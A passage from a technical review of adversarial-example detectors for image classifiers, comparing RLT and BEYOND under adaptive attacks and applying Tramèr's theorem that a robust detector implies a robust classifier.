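| 0.01, 5% FPR | 75.40% | 88.38% | 62.60% | 6.90% | 1.20% | 0.00% |
| 0.01, 50% FPR | 99.58% | 98.81% | 83.70% | 23.40% | 46.00% | 7.00% |
| 8/255, 5% FPR | 33.70% | 13.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 8/255, 50% FPR | 80.77% | 48.20% | 28.20% | 1.60% | 38.00% | 8.00% |

RLT did best in three of the four rows. BEYOND did better in the first, which combines the small budget with few false alarms and is the setting an operator would most want. The 50% rows have little practical value, because the system would reject half of its ordinary users.

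In a second test, the attack targeted RLT's combined score directly. At 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate, system robust accuracy fell from 99.27% against PGD from an uninformed attacker to between 20.72% and 23.39%, depending on the attack's settings. That loss of about 76 to 79 points is much larger than nearly every difference between detectors in the main table.

These are averages over five runs, and with one setting the results varied by about 8 points between runs. An attacker could try several times and keep whichever attempt worked, so the figure for a persistent attacker is probably lower.

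Combining RLT with an adversarially trained classifier raised system robust accuracy to between 93.32% and 93.57% at the same budget and false positive rate. At a 25% false positive rate, the combination reached 93.97% to 95.40%. With the same kind of classifier, BEYOND reached 93.20% and a purification method by Mao and colleagues reached 75.09%. The classifier therefore seems to provide most of the protection that RLT lacks on its own, and with the classifier in place, choosing between RLT and BEYOND makes little difference to robust accuracy.

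The true level may be lower than 93%. Yun and colleagues counted only images that the classifier got right before the attack, so the figure leaves out the classifier's ordinary mistakes. They also report an adaptive attack on three other adversarially trained classifiers combined with their detector. The most robust of these withstood 55.88% of attacks on its own and 83.08% with the detector, about 10 points less than in the main test.

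The BEYOND results from He and colleagues contain a similar warning sign. With adversarially trained classifiers, the system's robust accuracy was 81.3% to 84.4% against AutoAttack, which ignored the detector, but 94.5% against an attacker who knew about it. An attacker who knows more should be able to do at least as much damage, so the informed attack was too weak unless the two tests used different classifiers or counted different images.

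None of these tests includes DkNN, LID or LNG. He and colleagues write that informed attackers can get past DkNN and LNG, but they don't measure how often. Kaul and colleagues tested their own neighbour-based detector, but they withheld its secret bits from the attacker (Section 3), a handicap that RLT's attacker didn't have. These experiments therefore can't show whether giving up a reference set makes a system easier or harder for an informed attacker to beat.

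### What a very strong detector would imply

Readers can also judge high scores by a theorem in Florian Tramèr's *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Tramèr proves that anyone with a robust detector could build a robust classifier from it, though one too slow to be practical. The classifier would be at least as robust to changes of size ε/2 as the detector is to changes of size ε.

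Here, a detector means the whole system, judged by the strict standard from Section 1: it must label the clean image correctly and never accept an altered version within ε under a wrong label. The new classifier takes two steps:

1. If the system accepts the image, use its label.
2. If the system rejects the image, search every image within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and use that label.

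Suppose ε is 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, and an attacker has changed a photograph of a dog by up to 4 steps per value. If the system rejects the altered photograph, the classifier searches all images within 4 steps of it for one the system accepts. The search must find one, because the clean photograph is within that range and the system accepts it. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 steps from the clean photograph, and a robust system never accepts an image within that distance under a wrong label, so the label must be right.

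Nobody could run this search in practice, because each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image could take up to nine settings, which makes about 10²⁹³¹ candidates. But the theorem is useful because the construction needs no new training data, and robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a shortage of data than of computing power. For example, adversarial training can already make a network robust on every CIFAR-10 image it trains on, but the robustness doesn't fully carry over to new images. If a detector implies a far better classifier from the same data, its developers are therefore claiming a breakthrough, even if they don't realise it.

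To check published claims, Tramèr converts them with a simple bound:

robust accuracy ≥ 100% − FPR − missed attacks − the classifier's ordinary errors

When the results were compared with the best classifiers at half the budget, 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier better than any known at the time. For LID on handwritten digits, the implied accuracy was at least 99%, against 72% for the best real classifier. For the Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10, it was 81% against 59%, and for feature squeezing on ImageNet, 67% against 54%. Implausible claims came from detectors that store samples, averages or nothing. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later researchers broke many of them.

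The same calculation applies to RLT. Under PGD at 8/255, with a 5% false positive rate, RLT misses 0.73% of attacks, and its classifier mislabels 7.51% of clean images. The bound is therefore 100 − 5 − 0.73 − 7.51, or about 86.8%. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison, trained without extra data, reached 79% at 4/255. Treating the PGD result as robustness to all attacks would amount to claiming an improvement of almost 8 points over that classifier.

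RLT's result against the informed attacker, 20.72% to 23.39%, is far below 79%, so it doesn't imply any such thing. The combination with an adversarially trained classifier does need scrutiny. If that classifier labelled 85% of clean images correctly, a system robust accuracy of 93.3% on those images would mean 79.3% of all images. Subtracting up to 5 points for false alarms would leave 74% to 79%, roughly equal to the record, with a detector built around a network of only 1.73 million parameters. That isn't impossible, and classifiers have improved since Tramèr's comparison, but stronger attacks may well lower the figure.

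The theorem also works in reverse, so a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector that is robust at ε, although that detector may reject many more clean images. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this relationship closely. The best certified classifier in the comparison was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255, and a certified detector was robust on 37% at 8/255. With current techniques, then, allowing a model to reject inputs seems to about double the perturbation size it can withstand at similar robust accuracy.

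Neither direction depends on how the detector works, so the limit is the same with or without a reference set. The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the size of a change to pixel values. The usual measure for a printed patch stuck onto a scene doesn't obey it, and a jailbreak prompt has no original to measure from, so the theorem sets no limit on detectors for either.
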